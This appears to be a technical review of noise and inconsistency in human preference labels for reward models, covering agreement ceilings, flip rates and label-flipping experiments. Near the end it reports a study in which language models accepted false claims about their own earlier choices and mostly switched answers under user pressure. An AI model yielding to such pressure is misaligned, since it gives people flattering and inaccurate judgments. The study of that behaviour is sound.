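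*AttuneBench* reports a single case consistent with this. Weeks after taking part in a conversation, one annotator tried to reproduce their own choices between responses and matched 60% of them, slightly below their average of 64% when predicting other people's choices.

How consistently people repeat their own judgments depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This test is more lenient than a two-way choice, but similarity is probably also easier to judge consistently than quality.

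### Answers without a settled opinion

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same survey question about policy months apart, their answers were often almost uncorrelated. He introduced the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people who have no real opinion but respond anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Constructed preferences are a milder problem, in which people form a judgment on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

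In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that both occur in the data used to train language models. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, and conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than confined to a few unreliable people.

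These rates are probably too high, because only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases involved identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different ratings to different texts, which may be reasonable.

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as a consistent annotator should.

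The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test of consistency. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But the average ratings for these two prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so many people may have seen a real difference between them. On a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

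### The 44 repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. They read and classified each one, considering, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content.

- They labeled 25 cases (57%) non-attitudes. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
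- They labeled 14 (32%) constructed preferences. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- Four (9%) were measurement artifacts, meaning confusion about the task or inattention. One annotator gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- One case (2%) was a real but unsettled preference, about a model agreeing with a political statement.

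Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful, but the result follows partly from their method, because they used the type of content to decide whether a stable preference was plausible. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. Since they examined only inconsistent ratings, the 57% does not measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

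PRISM's design suggests a simpler explanation for some of the 44. After the first turn of a conversation, participants saw two responses sampled from the same model and rated them side by side. Short replies can easily be identical. Someone who gave 100 to one copy and 50 to the other may have mistakenly moved only one of the two sliders rather than changed their mind.

### Effects on the final labels

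Inconsistent judgments matter most if they push the combined result in one direction. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random. The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. According to the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

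However, the ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm looks more consistent than one who gives 90 to a request for methods and 20 to a question about the academic literature, even if the second annotator would give the same ratings next month. Li and colleagues designed the prompts in each theme to differ in severity, so the 13-point difference may show only that people who draw finer distinctions also find fewer prompts harmful.

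The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or just under 19%. Filtering out the less consistent annotators would then account for 17, or 11%. Some of those verdicts would probably have changed after dropping a random half of the annotators, since so many prompts were borderline.

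Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain annotators' inconsistencies, which varied with wording and content and persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen such people out in advance.

Another objection is that researchers could extend the Bradley-Terry model with terms for unreliable annotators and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but argue that responses containing no information need different treatment from responses that depend on the wording of the question. This seems right, although a developer would need to repeat or reword items to tell the two kinds of response apart.

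The hardest objection to answer is that errors may average out over a large dataset and do little harm to the trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic errors would not average out, but they did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. They also concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets. They accept that human feedback may matter less as automatic checks spread, but point out that safety training and personalization still depend on it.

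### What repeated items can and cannot detect

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between so that they don't just remember their answer. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is too few to rank individuals. An annotator who gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

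*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want household robots and similar machines to do, has each participant answer the same 20 scenarios twice to distinguish personal preferences from accidental answers. If someone makes the same unusual choice both times, it probably reflects their actual preference.

When an annotator answers the same item differently the second time, the reason can be hard to identify. The annotator may have slipped, or may never have had a view. They may also have a stable opinion that the two responses are about equally good, in which case a forced choice between them will often change. Other checks can help distinguish these causes. Items with obvious answers detect inattention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for example, annotators gave identical responses the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 checks. Rewording a question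 tests whether annotators are forming their preferences on the spot, and swapping the order of the responses shows whether position affects the choice.

None of these checks would detect an annotator who consistently applies an unintended meaning. Suppose the developer uses "helpful" to mean that the user can act on the answer, but one annotator takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could judge the same items the same way every time and still disagree with the other. Their disagreement would look like a difference in values, although they might agree completely if they knew what the developer meant. To detect this problem, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the criteria, or test whether particular items work differently for different groups of annotators.

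An entire team of annotators can even agree on an unintended meaning. Kraus and Kroll describe how UCLA researchers, intent on high agreement, devised categories for television violence. The researchers got high agreement, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

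## From an agreement rate to a limit on accuracy

Even without knowing why annotators disagree, one can work out the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting their choices. For a given preference pair, let q be the share of the annotator pool who would choose the more popular response, which lies between ½ and 1. If 80% would choose beach summary A, q is 0.8, whether the other 20% misclicked or wanted something different from a summary.

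Two annotators drawn at random both choose the popular response with probability q², and both choose the other one with probability (1 − q)². Writing E[ ] for the average over all pairs in the dataset, the expected agreement rate is

A = E[q² + (1 − q)²]

Suppose a model must then predict the choice of one more annotator drawn at random. It sees the two responses but not who is judging them, so it can do no better than name the popular response every time. It will be right with probability q on each pair, and on average its accuracy will be

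C = E[q]

This C is the noise ceiling for one fresh label. (In Cohen's formula, C stood for chance agreement instead.) Statisticians call 1 − C the Bayes error.

### What the agreement rate implies

Let d = 2q − 1 be the popular response's lead, meaning the share of people who choose it minus the share who don't. Substituting d for q gives

A = (1 + E[d²]) / 2

C = (1 + E[d]) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so A cannot exceed C. They are equal only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. In the other direction, the average of d² is at least the square of the average of d, so E[d] is at most √E[d²], which equals √(2A − 1). Together these give

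A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

C reaches the upper limit when q is the same for every pair. For two-way choices in random order, 2A − 1 equals kappa. The last two columns of the table assume that every pair has a correct answer and that all annotators err equally often. Their derivation is below.

| Agreement A | Kappa | Ceiling C | Flip rate ε | Labels needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
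| 55% | 0.10 | 55% to 66% | 34% | 10 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | 60% to 72% | 28% | 5 times |
| 65% | 0.30 | 65% to 77% | 23% | 3.3 times |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73% to 84% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 77% | 0.54 | 77% to 87% | 13% | 1.9 times |
| 90% | 0.80 | 90% to 95% | 5% | 1.3 times |

### Models that beat the agreement rate

Many researchers treat the agreement rate itself as the ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, was that agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) looked for the origin of this idea. Boguslav and Cohen found prominent researchers asserting it but nobody citing evidence for it, and a professional literature search service found none either. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had scored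 above the agreement rate.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reproduced the effect in simulations. In the simplest one, two simulated annotators labeled each item at random, using the same item-dependent probabilities. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at 0.16. The formulas above roughly predict this, since they place the best possible kappa between a model and one annotator, 2C − 1, between 0.16 and √0.16 = 0.40.

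Richie and colleagues then made the simulations harder by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them more consistent, and hiding one of the variables they used from the model. A model that always gave its best guess still beat the agreement rate in 26 of 27 settings. The exception combined very consistent annotators, identical thresholds and a hidden variable that mattered a good deal.

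Like a majority vote, such a model always names the popular response, so it disagrees with an annotator only when the annotator makes an unusual choice. Beating the agreement rate is therefore not evidence that the model is superhuman. Testing that would require giving people the model's task of predicting what others will choose.

### Two datasets with 73% agreement

An agreement rate of 73%, about what OpenAI measured in its early projects, can come from very different datasets. In one, every pair has q = 0.839. In another, everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and is evenly split on the other 54%.

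| | Every pair has q = 0.839 | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 73% | 73% |
| Ceiling for one fresh label | 83.9% | 73% |
| Three annotators all agree | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Five annotators split 5–0 | 42% | 49% |
| Five annotators split 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| Five annotators split 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

Extra labels help only in the dataset where q is always 0.839. There, a majority of three annotators picks the more popular response with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 93%, and a majority of five picks it 97% of the time. In the dataset with coin flips, one label is enough to identify the more popular response in each unanimous pair, and extra labels can't help with the other pairs because their two responses are equally popular.

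Two or three labels per pair are not enough to tell which dataset one has. Two people agree with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q), and three people all agree with probability 1 − 3q(1 − q). Across a dataset, both rates depend only on the average of q(1 − q), so the third label adds no information about how q varies. Four people all agree with probability 1 − 4q(1 − q) + 2q²(1 − q)², and the average of the squared term does depend on how q varies. With five labels, the share of 4–1 splits is 40% in one dataset and 17% in the other, so 100 pairs would usually be enough to tell which dataset one has.

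In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare graphic designs from four image generators. The panels split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. This implies 57.6% agreement between two designers, so the ceiling on accuracy against one new label is at most 69.5%. If every pair had the same q, the splits would be about 17%, 39% and 45%. A mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips would give about 21%, 27% and 53%. The designers' votes fit a small lead for one design on nearly every pair much better than they fit this mixture. Also using the average of [q(1 − q)]² narrows the ceiling to about 63–69%, before allowing for sampling error.

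A panel's votes show how large the minority is on each pair but not why it disagrees. Zhu and colleagues also looked for the reason, by checking for cycles in which the majority prefers design 1 to design 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. They expected that if the designers belonged to factions with different tastes, cycles would be more common than under random voting. Cycles appeared on 6% to 15% of prompts, against 21% for random votes, so they concluded that there were no factions. The test is weaker than they suggest, because factions don't always produce cycles. If a panel of five contained just two factions, each with its own fixed ranking, the larger one would always have the majority and there would be no cycles.

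### Disagreement is not the flip rate

Much of the research on noisy preference data assumes that every pair has a correct answer and that each recorded label is wrong with probability ε, the flip rate. If two annotators err independently at this rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Rearranging gives

(1 − 2ε)² = 2A − 1 = κ

With 73% agreement, 1 − 2ε is √0.46, or 0.68, so each annotator's error rate ε is about 16%. The disagreement rate of 27% is higher because either annotator's mistake can cause a disagreement. If each annotator were wrong 27% of the time, they would agree on only 61% of pairs.

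*Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats the disagreement rate as the flip rate. It reports agreement of 57% to 76% among human annotators, dataset labels and two language models on Reddit summaries, and concludes that roughly 25% to 45% of labels are noise. If all the raters were equally accurate, those agreement rates would imply flip rates of about 14% to 31%. For raters with different flip rates ε₁ and ε₂, kappa is (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂), so the disagreement rate equals one rater's flip rate only if the other rater never makes a mistake.

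The conversion also helps interpret experiments that flip labels on purpose. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites human agreement of 73% and 76% as a guide to the noise in preference data, and includes tests with 30% of labels flipped. These flips are applied to labels that already contain mistakes. The combined value of 1 − 2ε is the product of the values for the two sources of flips. If labels start with a 16% flip rate and then undergo 30% random flipping, the combined value is 0.68 × 0.40 ≈ 0.27, which gives a total flip rate of 36%. Two annotators who each erred at that rate would agree on 54% of pairs. At a 45% flip rate, the highest short of pure chance in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), they would agree on 50.5%.

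### How many more labels noisy data needs

Suppose that annotators who never slipped would choose the shorter of two summaries 60% of the time. With a flip rate of 16%, they choose it 56.8% of the time, because flips shrink the 10-point lead over chance by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The random variation in each label hardly changes. The number of labels needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so flips multiply it by

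1 / (1 − 2ε)² = 1 / κ

At a kappa of 0.46, this factor is 2.2, so a tendency that would show up clearly in 10,000 clean labels needs about 22,000 noisy ones. At a kappa of 0.10, it needs 100,000.

This rule is rough, and it works best when the tendency explains a small part of each choice, as most features of a response probably do. It also assumes the same flip rate on every pair, which isn't true of the dataset with 54% coin flips. There, the preference for shorter summaries would show up only on the other 46% of pairs, and the overall rate would fall to 54.6%. Someone who couldn't tell the two kinds of pairs apart would then need nearly five times as many labels, a factor of about 1/κ² instead of 1/κ.

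### Measured accuracy and what a model has learned

The ceiling C limits a model's score against single labels. It does not limit how often the model picks the better response. With a flip rate of 16%, a reward model that is always right will still appear to be wrong on 16% of a test set. If it picks the correct response with probability t, its measured accuracy m is t(1 − ε) + (1 − t)ε, which gives

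t = (m − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

A reward model might match single labels 73% of the time, exactly as often as annotators match each other. If every pair has q = 0.839, the model picks the popular response on 84% of pairs, about as often as one annotator does, and can still improve a lot. If annotators are evenly split on 54% of the pairs, the same 73% means that the model already picks the preferred response on every pair where they have a preference.

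Scoring the model against a majority label raises the ceiling when annotators disagree by mistake. If q is 0.839 on every pair, the limit rises to 93% with a majority of three and 97% with a majority of five. The limit stays at 50% on pairs where annotators are equally likely to choose either response. A model can also be more accurate than its training labels, since independent mistakes tend to cancel over many similar pairs.

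*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) mixes these targets up. In the study, 203 travel experts compared pairs of itineraries, with three experts per pair and three possible answers. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time. If each expert gives the correct answer with probability r and each wrong answer equally often, agreement is r² + (1 − r)²/2, so the paper correctly estimates individual accuracy, r, at 83.9%. Its automatic score matched the experts' verdicts on 60.29% of pairs. The paper adjusted this to 68.9% for noise and described it as about 82% of the human ceiling. But those verdicts were majority votes, which contain fewer mistakes than single votes and need less adjustment. Under the paper's own noise model, the adjusted figure should be about 61%.

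### Estimating the ceiling from a panel

The obvious way to estimate C is to average the winner's share of the votes across all pairs. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proved that this estimate is right on average if the shares are those of the whole population. With only a few votes per pair, the estimate tends to be too high, because chance alone can give one side a lead. If five people choose by flipping coins, the winning share averages 69%, although nobody could predict their choices more than half the time. In the dataset with 54% coin flips, five votes per pair would give an estimate of 83% instead of 73%.

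Adding votes reduces this bias more slowly when pairs are close. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that with m votes per item, the bias falls in proportion to 1/m on items with a clear majority, but only 1/√m on evenly split ones. The paper calculated a bias below 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version of a standard image test set with about 50 votes per image, but those images were mostly easy. With 50 votes on an evenly split preference pair, the leading response would still get about 56% of the votes on average.

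One remedy is to split the panel, using some annotators' votes to predict the more popular response and the others' votes to test that prediction. Chance leads in the first group then no longer inflate the score. Ishida and colleagues proved that the result is unbiased if one knows for certain which response is more popular. A small first group sometimes predicts the wrong response, which makes the estimate too low. With five votes, four to predict and one to test, the dataset where q is always 0.839 gives an estimate of 79%, while the average winning share gives 85%. On average, the true ceiling therefore lies between the two estimates.

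*TASTE* shows how much the choice matters. Zhu and colleagues report a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula averages the share of votes that went to the winning option, so it counts each designer's own vote in the majority. Leaving that vote out, and counting ties among the other four as half right, gives 60%. A small model trained on their data scored 61.1%, which is 13 points below the reported ceiling but close to the 60% figure, so it may predict the panel about as well as another designer would.

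In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) applied several estimators to GoEmotions, a collection of texts labeled for emotion by about three annotators each. With seven emotion classes, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, so the same classifier could look far from the ceiling or already at it. Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. Inoshita also treats a score above the estimated ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is wrong or that test labels have leaked, which is a sensible rule for reward models too.

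### Numerical ratings

When annotators give ratings instead of choices, the usual ceiling is on correlation. Classical test theory splits each rating into a true score and an independent error. Reliability, ρ, is the true scores' share of the total variance, and it equals the correlation between two people's ratings. Averaging k ratings raises it according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

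Even a model that knew every true score would correlate with these averages at only √ρ_k, because the errors in them are unpredictable.

Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 street scenes looked. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. Averaging 7.4 ratings per image raised the reliability to 0.54, which put the ceiling on a model's correlation with the averaged ratings at 0.737. Their model's correlation was 0.262, or 35% of that ceiling, so disagreement among raters explains only part of its weakness. Against single ratings, the ceiling would be √0.138 = 0.37, nearly three times the correlation between two people's ratings. This square root plays the same role as √κ does for two-way choices.

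### Information-theoretic bounds

Another approach measures disagreement in bits. The entropy of one annotator's choice is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The entropy of a label is 1 bit when annotators split evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. At q = 0.839, it is 0.64 bits, so a label carries at most 0.36 bits of information about the correct answer. Fano's inequality converts entropy into a minimum error rate. Inoshita points out that for a single two-way choice this minimum is exactly 1 − q, the Bayes error already derived.

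Fano's inequality gives a weaker bound when applied to an average over many pairs. In the dataset with 54% coin flips, the average entropy is 0.54 bits, so the inequality allows accuracy of up to 88%. The true ceiling is 73%, and the agreement rate alone gives a tighter upper bound of 84%.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, uses Fano's inequality for a broader question, namely how well a learner could work out what people want. Suppose there are M equally likely possibilities and the feedback carries at most I bits about which one is true. The learner then picks the wrong one with probability at least

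1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits of feedback, the error rate is at least 50%. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome this limit. That is right if the information is lost before labeling, for example because annotators share a poor understanding of their own values. But if each label has its own independent errors, more labels on the same question increase the information I. For a choice between two responses, log₂ M is 1 and the bound is never above zero, so it sets no ceiling on reward-model accuracy.

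### When the assumptions fail

The flip-rate formula and the majority-vote figures assume that annotators err independently and equally often on every item. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) provides data to check this, because its images already had reference labels. Workers sorted small images into ten categories, and a single label was wrong about 17.7% of the time. If errors were independent, three workers would all agree on about 56% of images, and at least two of the three would be wrong on 8.3%. They actually all agreed on 60%, and the combined label was wrong on 9.0%. Mistakes cluster on difficult images, so extra votes help somewhat less than the formula predicts. Preference pairs probably vary in difficulty at least as much as these images.

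The ceiling also assumes that the test labels come from the same pool of annotators, working under the same conditions, as the labels used to measure agreement. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes a set of brain recordings labeled by a single team. Agreement between different experts, typically 82% to 88%, did not cap a model's accuracy on this set, because the model could learn that team's habits. Ushio and colleagues describe a similar mismatch with images. People relabeled a test set from shrunken versions of the pictures, and their disagreement implied a minimum error rate higher than a model had achieved on the original labels.

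For the same reason, a model given the annotator's identity can exceed C. If half the pool always prefers detailed summaries and half always prefers short ones, C is 50%, but a model given each annotator's group can reach 100% accuracy. The remaining limit is the annotator's own inconsistency. Repeated judgments of ChatGPT responses were 68% consistent, which implies an upper bound of 80% even for a model tailored to each person.

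If annotators follow different rules, a model that fits one of them may do badly on another. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest disagreement between any two annotators limits how much worse a model can do when the annotator changes. The average disagreement can understate this limit. In *AttuneBench*, the average was about 42%, but one pair disagreed 51% of the time, so a model that perfectly copied either annotator would be wrong about the other more than half the time.

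Finally, the flip rate is an error rate only if annotators have no shared bias. If 90% of them prefer a confident but false answer, q is 0.9, and a model that always chooses the false answer reaches the ceiling.

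## How a reward model averages over noisy labels

Most preference pairs have only one label, so a reward model usually can't average several opinions about the same pair. Instead, it averages over different pairs that resemble each other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain that it has to do this because preference datasets have too few comparisons to score each response separately. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a typical response appears in a single comparison, so a dataset of N responses has only N/2. The Bradley-Terry model works well for ranking chatbots by public vote because each chatbot appears in many comparisons. In one such ranking, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each.

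A reward model needs fewer because it computes scores from features of the text, much as an analyst might rate a new sports team from its players and budget. Suppose one annotator prefers beach summary A, which mentions that the young man is nervous, while another annotator compares summaries of a different post and prefers the one that omits the writer's feelings. Although the two labels concern different pairs, they affect some of the same weights in the network. The first label raises the credit a summary gets for mentioning feelings, and the second lowers it.

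### Where the margin settles

Suppose a reward model does not distinguish between the pairs in a large group, so it gives them all the same margin m, the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one. Suppose also that everyone would choose the better response in each pair, but random flips have reversed a share ε of the labels.

Each label pulls on the margin with a weight equal to the probability that the model gives to the opposite choice. A correct label therefore pulls m up with weight σ(−m), and a flipped label pulls it down with weight σ(m). The pulls balance when

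(1 − ε) · σ(−m) = ε · σ(m)

Since σ(m)/σ(−m) equals e^m, the margin settles at

m = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

For ε = 16%, the flip rate implied by 73% agreement, this is ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66.

| Margin m | Upward pull, 0.84 · σ(−m) | Downward pull, 0.16 · σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1.66 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

At a margin of 1.66, the model gives the better response an 84% chance of being chosen, which matches the share of correct labels. Without flipped labels to pull it down, the margin would keep growing as long as training continued.

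Annotators would disagree on most real pairs even without flips. If a share p of them would choose a response, flips change the recorded share to ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the margin settles at the value that predicts this share. With ε at 16%, a margin that would have been 3 becomes 1.44, and a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.34. Both shrink, but the order of the responses stays the same.

### Smaller margins in the same order

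For pairs that everyone would judge the same way, the margin settles at 0.85 with 30% of labels flipped, 0.41 with 40% and 0.20 with 45%. It reaches zero at 50%, so given enough similar pairs, random flips shrink the margin but reverse the ranking only if they affect more than half the labels.

The number of pairs needed depends on the flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, the majority label among 25 similar pairs is wrong about 15% of the time, and among 101 pairs about 2% of the time. With 16% flipped, the majority label among 25 pairs is almost never wrong. This is another form of the rule that the number of labels needed grows as 1/κ.

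The importance of smaller margins depends on how the developer uses the scores. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, because the best model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β). Halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty β, so a developer could compensate with a smaller β. This would be an imperfect correction, because flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones.

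### Responses with too few comparisons

Averaging fails when a response has little in common with the rest of the data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison, even though it is worse. If it wins, no other label contradicts the result, so the loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises above the first's. A language model trained on these scores would choose the third response.

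This example is an extreme case because its three responses share no features. But a large network that sees the same pairs repeatedly can learn to recognize each pair and fit its label separately. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that a reward model's loss on test data can rise after one pass through the training set. The common practice of stopping after one pass therefore helps preserve the averaging.

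Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that standard training forces reward models to memorize wrong labels. They prove that the average loss is a weighted sum of the losses on correct and wrong labels, so reducing it means fitting both. The same is true of the balance described above, but there the model learns a smaller margin instead of memorizing a mistake. To memorize a wrong label, a model must also be able to distinguish the mislabeled pair from similar, correctly labeled pairs.

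### Experiments with random flips

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* was an early test of how much random label flipping reward models can withstand. It used four public datasets and four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy on held-out pairs each reward model kept when 30% of the training labels were flipped. HH-RLHF is the public dataset from Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic.

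| Training data | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |

The paper concludes that flipping labels hardly affects performance until 30 to 40% of them are flipped. This is fair for UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the losses look smaller, because guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it, and the 78.9% that Llama2-7B kept on HH-RLHF would mean an accuracy of 55%. Llama2-7B also did worse on that dataset than the two smaller models. It may have memorized more of the flipped labels, although its chat version, which had already been trained on part of HH-RLHF, retained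 its accuracy well.

As more labels were flipped, the reward models assigned the preferred responses probabilities closer to one half, as the balance formula predicts. The probabilities moved fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, perhaps because those datasets already contained more mistakes. For UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because a model that always predicted 50% would have no gap.

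*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced labels with random ones, which reverses the preference only about half the time. Accuracy on the RewardBench test fell from 84.3% to 75.7% with half of the labels randomized, and to 53.2% with all of them randomized. Accuracy on safety questions stayed above 74% unless every label was random, probably because one response is usually much safer than the other.

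More data should help average out the noise. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model replaced the annotators. It provided the true score of every response, known as the gold score, and the labels for training smaller reward models. In one version, the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then used the smaller models to select responses and measured the best gold score this achieved.

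With or without noise, the gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was slightly looser with noise (R² of about 0.95 to 0.96, against 0.97 to 0.99), and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out. The gain may still grow more slowly with noise, even though the curves have a similar shape.

### When people do not notice a swapped choice

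Flip experiments assume there is a correct label to reverse. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions this by testing whether people stand by their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, they saw a response labeled as their selection and explained why it was better. In four cases per person, it was the response they had rejected.

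Participants failed to report the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%). One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then was shown a response that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% makes that example look more typical than it is. People clearly justified the swapped response in only 42 of the 200 explanations. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 71 were too vague to tell. Some people may have skimmed the page or remembered their choice without rereading the text. Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, so the 91% isn't an error rate for labels. The participants' own choices matched those in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, which is a better sign of noisy labels.

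Language models might replace human annotators, so Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen of them, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After a model had chosen a response, Wu told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some relied on their written reasoning, which was still in the conversation, to catch the error. When Wu had the models choose without writing out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost always caught the error.

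Models switched much more often under open pressure. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other response was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. An ordinary labeling job doesn't include such pressure. But if one model labels a whole dataset, its biases affect every label in the same direction, and averaging won't remove them.

### How many flips halve the margin

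In the third experiment, Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of reward model for one pass, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma-2 (2 billion). The average margin on unaltered test pairs fell by half at an estimated flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

The balance formula predicts that small margins will halve at a 25% flip rate and large ones at a lower rate, so Gemma's margins shrank less than predicted. Wu fitted the curve to only five flip rates, with three training runs at each for Gemma, so the exact rate at which margins halve is uncertain.

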